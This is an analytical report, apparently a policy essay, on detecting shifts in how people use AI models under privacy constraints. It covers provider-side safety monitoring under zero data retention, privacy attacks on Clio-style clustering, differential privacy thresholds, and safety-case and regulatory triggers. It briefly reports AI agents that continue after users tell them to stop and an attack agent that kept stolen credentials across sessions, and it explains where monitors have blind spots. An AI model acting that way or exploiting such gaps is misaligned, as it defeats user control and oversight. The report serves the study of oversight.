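Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still run a safety classifier on each request as it arrives. Anthropic keeps the classifier's results, so it could track changes in the scores. But it can't go back and check last month's requests for something the classifier didn't look for.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

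Invented figures can show how much connecting the two questions helps. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that 70% of attackers and 1% of other users ask each question. Seeing one question raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker to about 1 in 1,430. If the questions are independent within each group, seeing both raises it to about 1 in 21. That might justify a closer look, but most of the people flagged would be innocent. The real probability would probably be lower, because security professionals ask both questions as part of their work.

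### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days whenever a customer used Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or a later model of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a few approved reviewers can open it for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

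In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The company also said it did not want the data for training. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report that supports its concern about such attacks. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

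According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because retention conflicted with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a company has to notify its own customers and change contracts when it lets another supplier hold its data. It also says many customers work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review any alerts.

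On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for these customers called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. OpenAI therefore agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR until EFS was ready. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had reached public beta by 24 November.

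| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What the software analyses | Who receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ZDR | Not the provider | Not applicable | Each request separately | The provider |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The same, though eligible customers can add their own keys | Requests from the past 30 days | Anthropic |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer or OpenAI | The customer | Related requests together | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
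| EFS with all options on | The customer, in its cloud account | The customer | A rolling window of requests | The customer |

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a deployment that Google manages, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards itself, and the data stays in its environment.

Anthropic calls an EFS alert file a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to a safety case in the engineering sense. Security staff use the file, which contains no prompts or responses, to investigate a suspected incident.

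### What the new arrangements leave open

Customer-held keys keep the provider's staff from reading stored text, but the monitoring software still has to read it. Customers therefore need to know how that software works and what it sends out. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI had not published the technical details when it previewed its system. OpenAI promised a white paper for September. As an exception to zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

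Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI can still act in that case, because it learns the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe an equivalent signal to its own staff, so it is unclear how Anthropic would learn of misuse by a customer that ignored the alerts.

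### Would these systems notice a harmless-looking new use?

Anthropic says EFS looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI mentions people who probe its safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop. Checks for these signals would probably miss the marketing firm whose writing product turned into a medical triage service. The firm would do none of these things, and its requests would look legitimate even if no safety assessment had covered triage.

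The search for stolen credentials comes closest to drift detection, because it involves looking for abnormal behaviour. A sudden switch from marketing copy to patients' symptoms might count as abnormal, but EFS would alert the marketing firm, which already knows its product has changed.

The stored text would allow a better check. Software inside the protected environment could sort requests into categories of use and send the provider only the totals, much as ProxyDrift does with its labels. Neither company's announcement mentions this. If the text covers only the past 30 days, the software would also have to save each month's totals, or nobody could compare current use with use at launch.

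These arrangements also make it harder to keep the classifiers accurate. According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and at the cloud companies can't review conversations under EFS, and Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on them. If attackers change their methods, as they did in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak data, Anthropic has to learn about it from other traffic. Monitors that rely on human labels, such as Zhang and colleagues', would need the customer's staff to supply the labels.

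### Clio's four privacy layers

Anthropic keeps the text of ordinary consumer chats, but limits what its researchers can see of them. Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, shows them clusters instead of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection:

- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
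- The model that describes each cluster has similar instructions about private information.
- Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Private information here includes facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after the last layer.

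The safety team's runs keep small clusters and skip the final audit, because either privacy layer could remove the small or identifiable clusters the team is looking for. The team therefore can't safely publish its findings in the same form.

### Tests for leaks

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested cluster summaries in general, not Clio itself. He planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted conversations directly, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. The leaks stopped when he withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched known patterns. This is a weak test of the remedy because the patterns included the format of the planted strings. Mehta acknowledges that such filters miss identifying details in ordinary words, such as a description of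 someone's job and home town.

The remedy also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were probably very small. A monitor with these settings would still cover most of the traffic, but it would omit two fifths of the clusters, including any new use that had just begun to form a cluster.

*CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio against an attack. The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, added chats to the sample, and tried to work out the target's disease from the cluster summaries. The researchers left out the final audit and tested it separately.

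When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 34% of cases, or 39% with help from another language model. Guessing from the known facts alone was right in 22%. The highest rate was 81%, with Qwen models (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 65%). The advantage over guessing is modest for Claude, but the attacker could also tell which answers to trust. For 17 of 100 targets, a summary clearly matched the target and named a disease, and the attacker was right every time.

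In a further experiment, the audit flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Apparently it treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone, even though the attacker had used those facts to find the target.

Larger samples protected targets much better. When the sample had 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on Claude-based Clio revealed the disease for only 2% of targets, again without errors.

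### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether the attack was feasible. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic argues that planting conversations is impractical because it reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

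Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the clusters it planned to publish. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* argues that this audit did not rule out the attack, because outside researchers now design studies, and they or people they know could learn the details in advance. It adds that some malicious groups do send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

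Sampling supports Anthropic's position more than this exchange suggests. Each study in its pilot used about 250,000 conversations. If those were drawn from 500 million, an attacker who needed 50 planted chats in the sample would have to send about 100,000. The target's conversation would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled, whereas the *CLIOPATRA* experiments always included it. So an attack on one particular person through one study seems unlikely to succeed. The risk is greater if the attacker has thousands of possible victims and doesn't mind which of them are exposed.

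Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", which will protect privacy but hide more small uses. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from different users, raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would increase the smallest visible share from 0.02% to 0.2%. This would hide a group the size of the one OpenAI found to be emotionally reliant on ChatGPT (0.15%), even if all its conversations formed one cluster.

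Privacy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. In the pilot, Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. For this reason, it withdrew the answers to one question from the Oxford team's results. In its guidance, Anthropic warns researchers that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A monitor built on such a question would overstate harm.

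### Differential privacy

Even a table of counts can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% showing low frustration and 29% medium. A reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if Anthropic has hidden that row.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the results. Let *M* be the analysis, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation. The analysis is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

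Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7, so if a revealing summary has a 1% chance of appearing without someone's conversation in the data, it has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. A reader who sees the summary therefore learns little about whether that conversation was included. The δ term allows some additional probability, which should be tiny because it can cover outright disclosure.

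The definition also determines how many people must share a new use before a provider can publish it. Suppose each user counts once, in one category, and the provider adds noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, which exceeds a positive number *t* with probability ½*e*^(−ε*t*). The hardest case is a category with a single user. Without that user, the category would not exist and could not appear in the results, so with that user it may appear with a probability of at most δ. If the provider publishes only categories with a noisy count above *T*, then

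½*e*^(−ε(*T* − 1)) = δ, so *T* = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the threshold is about 21 users. A category with 15 users has a 0.1% chance of being published, one with 21 users about 50%, and one with 25 users about 99%.

That is a small price for a service with millions of users, but the threshold rises quickly under other conditions:

| Conditions, with a total δ of 10⁻⁹ | Threshold |
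|---|---|
| One report, one category per user, ε = 1 | 21 |
| The same with up to five categories per user | 109 |
| One report, one category per user, ε = 0.1 | 201 |
| Twelve monthly reports that share a total ε of 1 | 271 |
| 365 daily reports that share a total ε of 1 | About 9,500 |

The last two rows divide ε and δ equally among the reports. More refined methods would lower the daily figure considerably, but frequent monitoring would still use up the privacy budget, just as repeated statistical tests use up the permitted false alarm rate.

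Categories on a fixed list need no threshold, because the provider chose them before looking at the data, so their presence reveals nothing about users. The provider can publish noisy counts for them. At ε = 1, the noise is usually one or two users, which hardly matters for a category with thousands. The privacy protections therefore mainly make small new uses harder to detect.

### What Urania gains and loses

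Google's *Urania* applies differential privacy to the kind of clustering that Clio does. It finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters that seem too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and has a language model write each cluster's summary from the most common keywords alone. Since that model isn't given the conversations, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on its ability to leave out private details.

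The researchers tested the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics that also appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Much of the loss came from the private clustering step, which placed many centres far from any conversations.

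The values of ε for separate steps add up, and two other steps used 1 each. The total was therefore 17 in the weakest setting and 5 in the strongest. At 17, the guarantee allows one conversation to make a result 24 million times as likely, so it provides very little protection in the worst case. At 5, the factor is still about 148, and over 90% of the topics had disappeared at that setting.

An operator who checked only whether the summaries read well could miss most of the drift. At every setting, a language model judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in more than 60% of comparisons. But those comparisons measured how well each summary described a conversation, not whether topics were missing from the whole collection.

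Even a weak privacy guarantee can help against a practical attack. When *CLIOPATRA* attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the figure for one model was again 100%.

Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. If someone has 20 conversations about the same illness, the ε for all of them combined is 20 times as large, which means weaker privacy. The researchers leave protection for whole users to future work. They also leave updating the keyword list as new topics emerge, which matters for detecting drift because a new use may have no suitable keyword.

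Google has since applied the method to real users' prompts for making and editing images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026), a newer private system, points out that most earlier methods look for categories in one attribute at a time, such as topic or language. A monitor that does this could miss a change in how the attributes combine, as could ProxyDrift's alignment score.

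### When one customer is the new use

Differential privacy limits what published results reveal, but somebody still has to store the text and run the analysis, so it doesn't settle who should hold a bank's prompts. It could still let a provider collect usage totals from text that stays in customers' own clouds.

The provider would first have to decide whether the noise should protect individual employees or whole companies. If each employee counts once, the totals could still reveal a company's secret, such as a merger that 200 of its lawyers are working on. To protect companies, it would have to count each customer once. With the same ε and δ as before, about 21 customers would need to share a new use before the provider could expect to see it. The triage service belongs to a single marketing firm, so it would stay hidden however many patients used it.

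## Rules for acting on drift: safety cases, EU law and medical devices

If a provider finds a new use despite these limits, somebody has to decide how to respond. Setting out in advance what should prompt a response makes that decision quicker and harder to put off. Three schemes deal with parts of the problem: UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products; the European Union's AI rules; and the FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI.

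### Indicators tied to a claim

A safety case is usually a tree of claims. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest ones. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers keep up to date while the system is in use. UL 4600 puts this into practice with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). If the quantity crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated.

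Under this definition, a drift score is a safety performance indicator only if someone has written down which claim fails when the score gets too high.

Lagging indicators record harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as a count of unexpected fail-safe activations, give earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

An indicator that hasn't been triggered is weak evidence that its claim is true, because the claim can fail in a way the indicator doesn't measure. Most safety cases are also too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a long record of good performance counts only indirectly, when experts periodically review the case.

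### One breach, from alarm to revised argument

The San Francisco power cut shows how the procedure would work. The claim and thresholds are invented, as are the traffic figures, which are repeated from earlier.

Suppose the safety case claims that a robotaxi requesting confirmation at a dark traffic light gets an answer within two minutes. The indicator is the current waiting time, with a threshold of two minutes. If 100 requests arrive each hour and staff can answer only 60, the wait exceeds the threshold after three minutes.

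The operator learns from the alarm that the claim has failed, but not why. Ratiu and colleagues call for a root-cause analysis of every breach. Here it would show that the cars recognised the dark lights correctly and that staff received more requests than they could answer.

The operator also has to limit the danger during the analysis. Ratiu and colleagues describe options ranging from lower speeds to a smaller operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Waymo paused its service in the affected area, which falls within that range.

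Then engineers revise the argument. The evidence for the two-minute claim came from smaller outages, so the claim rested on an unstated assumption that requests would stay below 60 an hour. If cars request confirmation at one in 20 dark lights, requests stay below that limit only while the cars encounter fewer than 1,200 dark lights an hour. The revised claim would include this limit. A second claim would cover larger outages, in which the cars might leave the area or cross without confirmation, and it would need its own evidence, perhaps from simulations.

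The case also needs a better leading indicator. An alarm at 900 dark lights an hour would help if an outage spread slowly, but in a sudden one the count could pass 900 and 1,200 at almost the same time. It would be safer to estimate in advance how many dark lights the fleet would meet in the largest plausible outage, and recalculate whenever the fleet grows.

Ratiu and colleagues add indicators that check the other indicators. One raises an alarm when an accident happens without an earlier warning from indicators lower in the tree, and another when a fix fails to prevent the same breach from happening again. They describe this as initial work and had not yet validated it on a real fleet.

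### Safety cases for general models

Safety cases for the most capable AI models have mostly dealt with the decision to release them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this focus, because engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from early design until the system goes out of service. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. (Habli, who helped to introduce dynamic safety cases, is one of the authors, so this is not an independent endorsement of the idea.)

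*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that every operational safety case list the conditions for reassessing it, including a change in the scope of deployment. It warns that without such a mechanism, even a well-made case "degrades silently".

Lee and colleagues offer a template for AI systems that keep changing, with safety performance indicators linked to claims and dated evidence for each version. But it lists only changes that developers make, such as retraining a model or connecting it to new tools. A developer could follow the template closely and still have no procedure for a model that stays the same while its users change.

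### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats a change in how a model is used as a reason to act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Before releasing such a model, a provider that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model.

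The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or new tools.
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
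- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because the test results no longer carry over to the real world.

The third example describes drift directly, and drift can also lead to the fifth. Either would require a full new assessment of the systemic risks. If the provider can't show that the risks are still acceptable, it must add safeguards or, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

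The deadlines are stricter for changes to the model than for changes in its use. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If users have changed, the provider only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The Code also requires an update every six months for a provider's most capable models, but a provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting are the same as before. A provider whose users had changed completely could therefore skip the six-month update, although the general duty to update would still apply if the change undermined its justification.

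"Materially" has no numerical threshold, so the provider has considerable room to decide that a change is too small to matter. The Code is also voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

### The AI Act's high-risk rules

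The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software and many medical devices. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, in which the provider, sometimes with an outside body, shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

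A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, this is a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider set out the changes in advance and documented them. (The EU has since amended Article 43, and the Commission's online text did not yet include the amendments.)

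The definition covers changes to the system, so it fits drift badly. If the provider alters nothing and people bring different inputs, there may be no modification. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system with a new intended purpose should count as a new system, but the provider specifies that purpose, so users can't change it just by asking different questions.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through several borderline cases. In one, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it for every vacancy without adding data or functions. The unchanged software now ranks a different mix of applicants. CERRE leaves open whether this counts as a substantial modification and wants the AI Office to provide guidance.

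Drift is even harder to judge in general assistants, because they usually have no conformity assessment to compare later use with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it less clear whether this also applies when a company's personnel staff only use the assistant to summarise and compare CVs.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus.

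| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In application since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

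The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. But the Omnibus postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check compliance with, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

Systems released before the new dates are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On this wording, a private company's recruitment software released in 2026 could still be exempt in 2030 if its design stayed the same, even if its applicants had become entirely different.

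### Planned changes to medical devices

A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which covers changes the manufacturer expects to make. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

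This can speed up the response to drift that the manufacturer foresaw. For instance, the plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on data from recent patients whenever false alerts exceed 15%. The manufacturer could release the new version only if it caught at least 80% of sepsis cases in a fresh test and kept false alerts below 12%.

A plan helps much less with a use that nobody foresaw. Under the guidance, planned changes should keep a device within its intended use. If hospitals began using an adult sepsis model on children, the manufacturer would generally need to submit a new application before adapting the model for children.

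An approved change to one device can also cause drift in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, as its change plan allows, and its accuracy improves for older people. But a "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of patients, so the ward system may receive inputs outside the range its maker tested and become less reliable, even though it hasn't been changed.

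The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI devices after release. In September 2025, it requested public comment on how to measure their performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. This request creates no duties for manufacturers. The agency's contract with ECRI to help develop a tracking method dates only from November 2026.

### A general assistant that adjusts doses

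Suppose a general assistant handles a million conversations a day. At launch, 100 of them are from people asking how to adjust a dose of insulin or another medicine. A year later, the daily number is 1,000, and staff notice the cluster. These conversations have grown from 0.01% to 0.1% of the total, a change that a drift test on all traffic would almost certainly miss.

Say the safety case claims that at most one conversation in a million contains dosing advice that would seriously harm someone who followed it. If *w* is the share of dosing requests and *r* is the fraction of them that get a dangerous answer, the claim requires

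*w* × *r* ≤ 0.000001

At launch, this held as long as *r* was at most 1%, but now *r* can be at most 0.1%. If 300 tests produce no dangerous answers, they show with 95% confidence that *r* is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests. So the launch tests no longer support the claim, even if the model's answers have not become worse.

The provider has five main choices.

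| Response | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Watch | Existing tests cover these requests, and the claim holds even at the highest failure rate consistent with the results |
| Run targeted tests | The requests have become too common, or too different from the tested ones, for the old results to support the claim |
| Restrict the use | Tests or incident reports suggest that the claim is false, or a mistake could kill someone before the tests are finished |
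| Revise the safety case | An assumption has proved wrong, and new evidence supports a different claim |
| Withdraw the assistant | Restrictions don't work, or the dangerous failures extend well beyond dosing |

Here the tenfold rise justifies targeted tests straight away. If pharmacists wrote 300 cases resembling the live requests and six of the answers were dangerous, the failure rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Even at 0.7%, there would be seven dangerous answers per million conversations, seven times the limit, so the provider would have good grounds to restrict the use.

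It could have the assistant explain a medicine's leaflet but decline to calculate a personal dose and refer the user to a pharmacist. If this worked for 97% of dosing requests, the expected rate would fall to

0.001 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.6 per million

That is below the limit, but with a failure rate of 4.3% it would be 1.3 per million, so the provider couldn't yet put the original claim back into its safety case. The provider would also need to test the requests that slip through, because these may be worded unusually and get worse answers than the rest.

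Restricting the use can also do harm. Some people may have relied on the help, as with Michigan's paused sepsis alerts, and a diabetic who can't reach a pharmacist at night might guess instead. The provider should test whether the new replies lead people to safe help.

Withdrawing the whole assistant would be hard to justify on this evidence, because the restriction removes most of the danger without affecting other uses. Withdrawal might be easier to justify if the provider sold the model through an API and couldn't enforce the restriction on customers' products. Even then, the provider could first close the accounts concerned.

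Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, show how to set such responses in advance. In their example, a car operates normally while its road-sign classifier is over 70% accurate, drives more slowly between 40% and 70%, and stops driving itself below 40%. To estimate accuracy on the road, where there are no correct labels to check against, they add haze and blur to test images, measure the classifier's accuracy at each level, and train a second model to recognise the level of risk. A chatbot provider could copy the thresholds more easily than the monitor, because no list of distortions would produce every new kind of request.

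### Would any of the rules require a response?

Under the UL 4600 approach, the provider would have to respond if its safety case included the dosing claim and an indicator for it. A real safety case might well include neither, in which case discovering the cluster would be a reason to add both.

The Code of Practice lists a material change in use as a possible reason to update the Model Report, and a tenfold rise might qualify. But the provider has to update the report only if the change undermines its justification about systemic risks. Dosing errors probably wouldn't do that unless they became common enough to threaten public health across the EU. The Code also requires reports after harm has occurred. A provider covered by it would have to send an initial report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

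The AI Act's high-risk rules and the FDA's device rules depend largely on what a company intends its product to do. A general assistant doesn't become a medical device because patients start asking it about doses. If a software company built a dosing product on the same model and sold it to clinics, the product could need approval as a medical device in both the EU and the US. From August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements could also apply to it.

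In the simplest version of this case, where people just begin to ask, none of the three schemes clearly requires the provider to test or restrict anything. Whether it does so depends mostly on its own commitments.

### Alarm fatigue and growth

One objection to written triggers is that they will produce more alarms than staff can handle, such as the 292 false alarms a year from daily tests on 16 policy areas. If every alarm required a new safety assessment, staff would soon start ignoring them or raise the thresholds until the alarms stopped.

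The usual reply is that triggers should depend on safety claims instead of drift scores. Vardal and colleagues support this on technical grounds, noting that many unfamiliar inputs pose no safety risk. In the dosing example, an assistant could receive ten times as many requests for birthday poems without breaching any safety claim, but a much smaller rise in dosing requests would breach one.

This reply is right about demanding responses such as tests and restrictions, but drift scores are still useful because claims cover only the hazards somebody thought of. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests only after the problem had appeared, and before then there was no claim about it that could fail. A provider can look briefly at the traffic after each drift alarm, and run tests or impose restrictions only when a claim is threatened. At ten minutes each, checking the 292 false alarms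 would take about 49 hours a year.

Ratiu and colleagues also suggest that the operator should take immediate precautions if an indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach. A backlog then leads to a temporary restriction, whereas without this rule overloaded staff might ignore the alarms.

The other objection is that companies would be penalized for growing. If the assistant's traffic doubled with the same mix of requests, a claim about the rate of harm per million conversations would still hold, so growth alone would not set off a trigger. A claim that allows at most one dangerous answer a day would fail, because the expected number would double. A daily limit seems more appropriate for severe harms, because twice as many people would be at risk and a company with twice as many users can usually afford more testing.

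CERRE raises a similar concern about the AI Act. If too many updates counted as substantial modifications, companies might delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. It therefore wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a large one. Such checks would catch the slow change that a rolling reference misses. Companies with an interest in lighter rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to CERRE's series, but the concern is reasonable.

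Tying triggers to claims also gives providers an incentive to write vague claims, which can never fail. For example, "The assistant gives helpful health information" includes no threshold that could be exceeded. CERRE notes that providers of high-risk systems can choose how broadly to define their first assessment, and a broad definition means fewer later changes count as unforeseen. An outside reviewer should therefore check the claims and thresholds before release, when nobody yet knows which of them will be inconvenient.

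### What developers have committed to

Developers' own frameworks were much less specific than this in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The paper commends the developer for planning such a process but calls for detail on what would make an update necessary. It scores the developer at 23% for monitoring whether its safeguards continue to work. Under the quoted wording, the provider in the dosing example could do nothing, because "may" creates no duty and "necessary" is undefined.

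Companies that have signed the Code of Practice go somewhat further and must describe the points at which they will run extra, lighter evaluations. The Code's examples include elapsed time, computing power and user access, but not a new kind of use. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model's release, taking into account how people use their models now and how they will probably use them over the next year. A signatory that did this properly should notice a tenfold rise in dosing questions at its next review, but that could be almost a year after the rise began.
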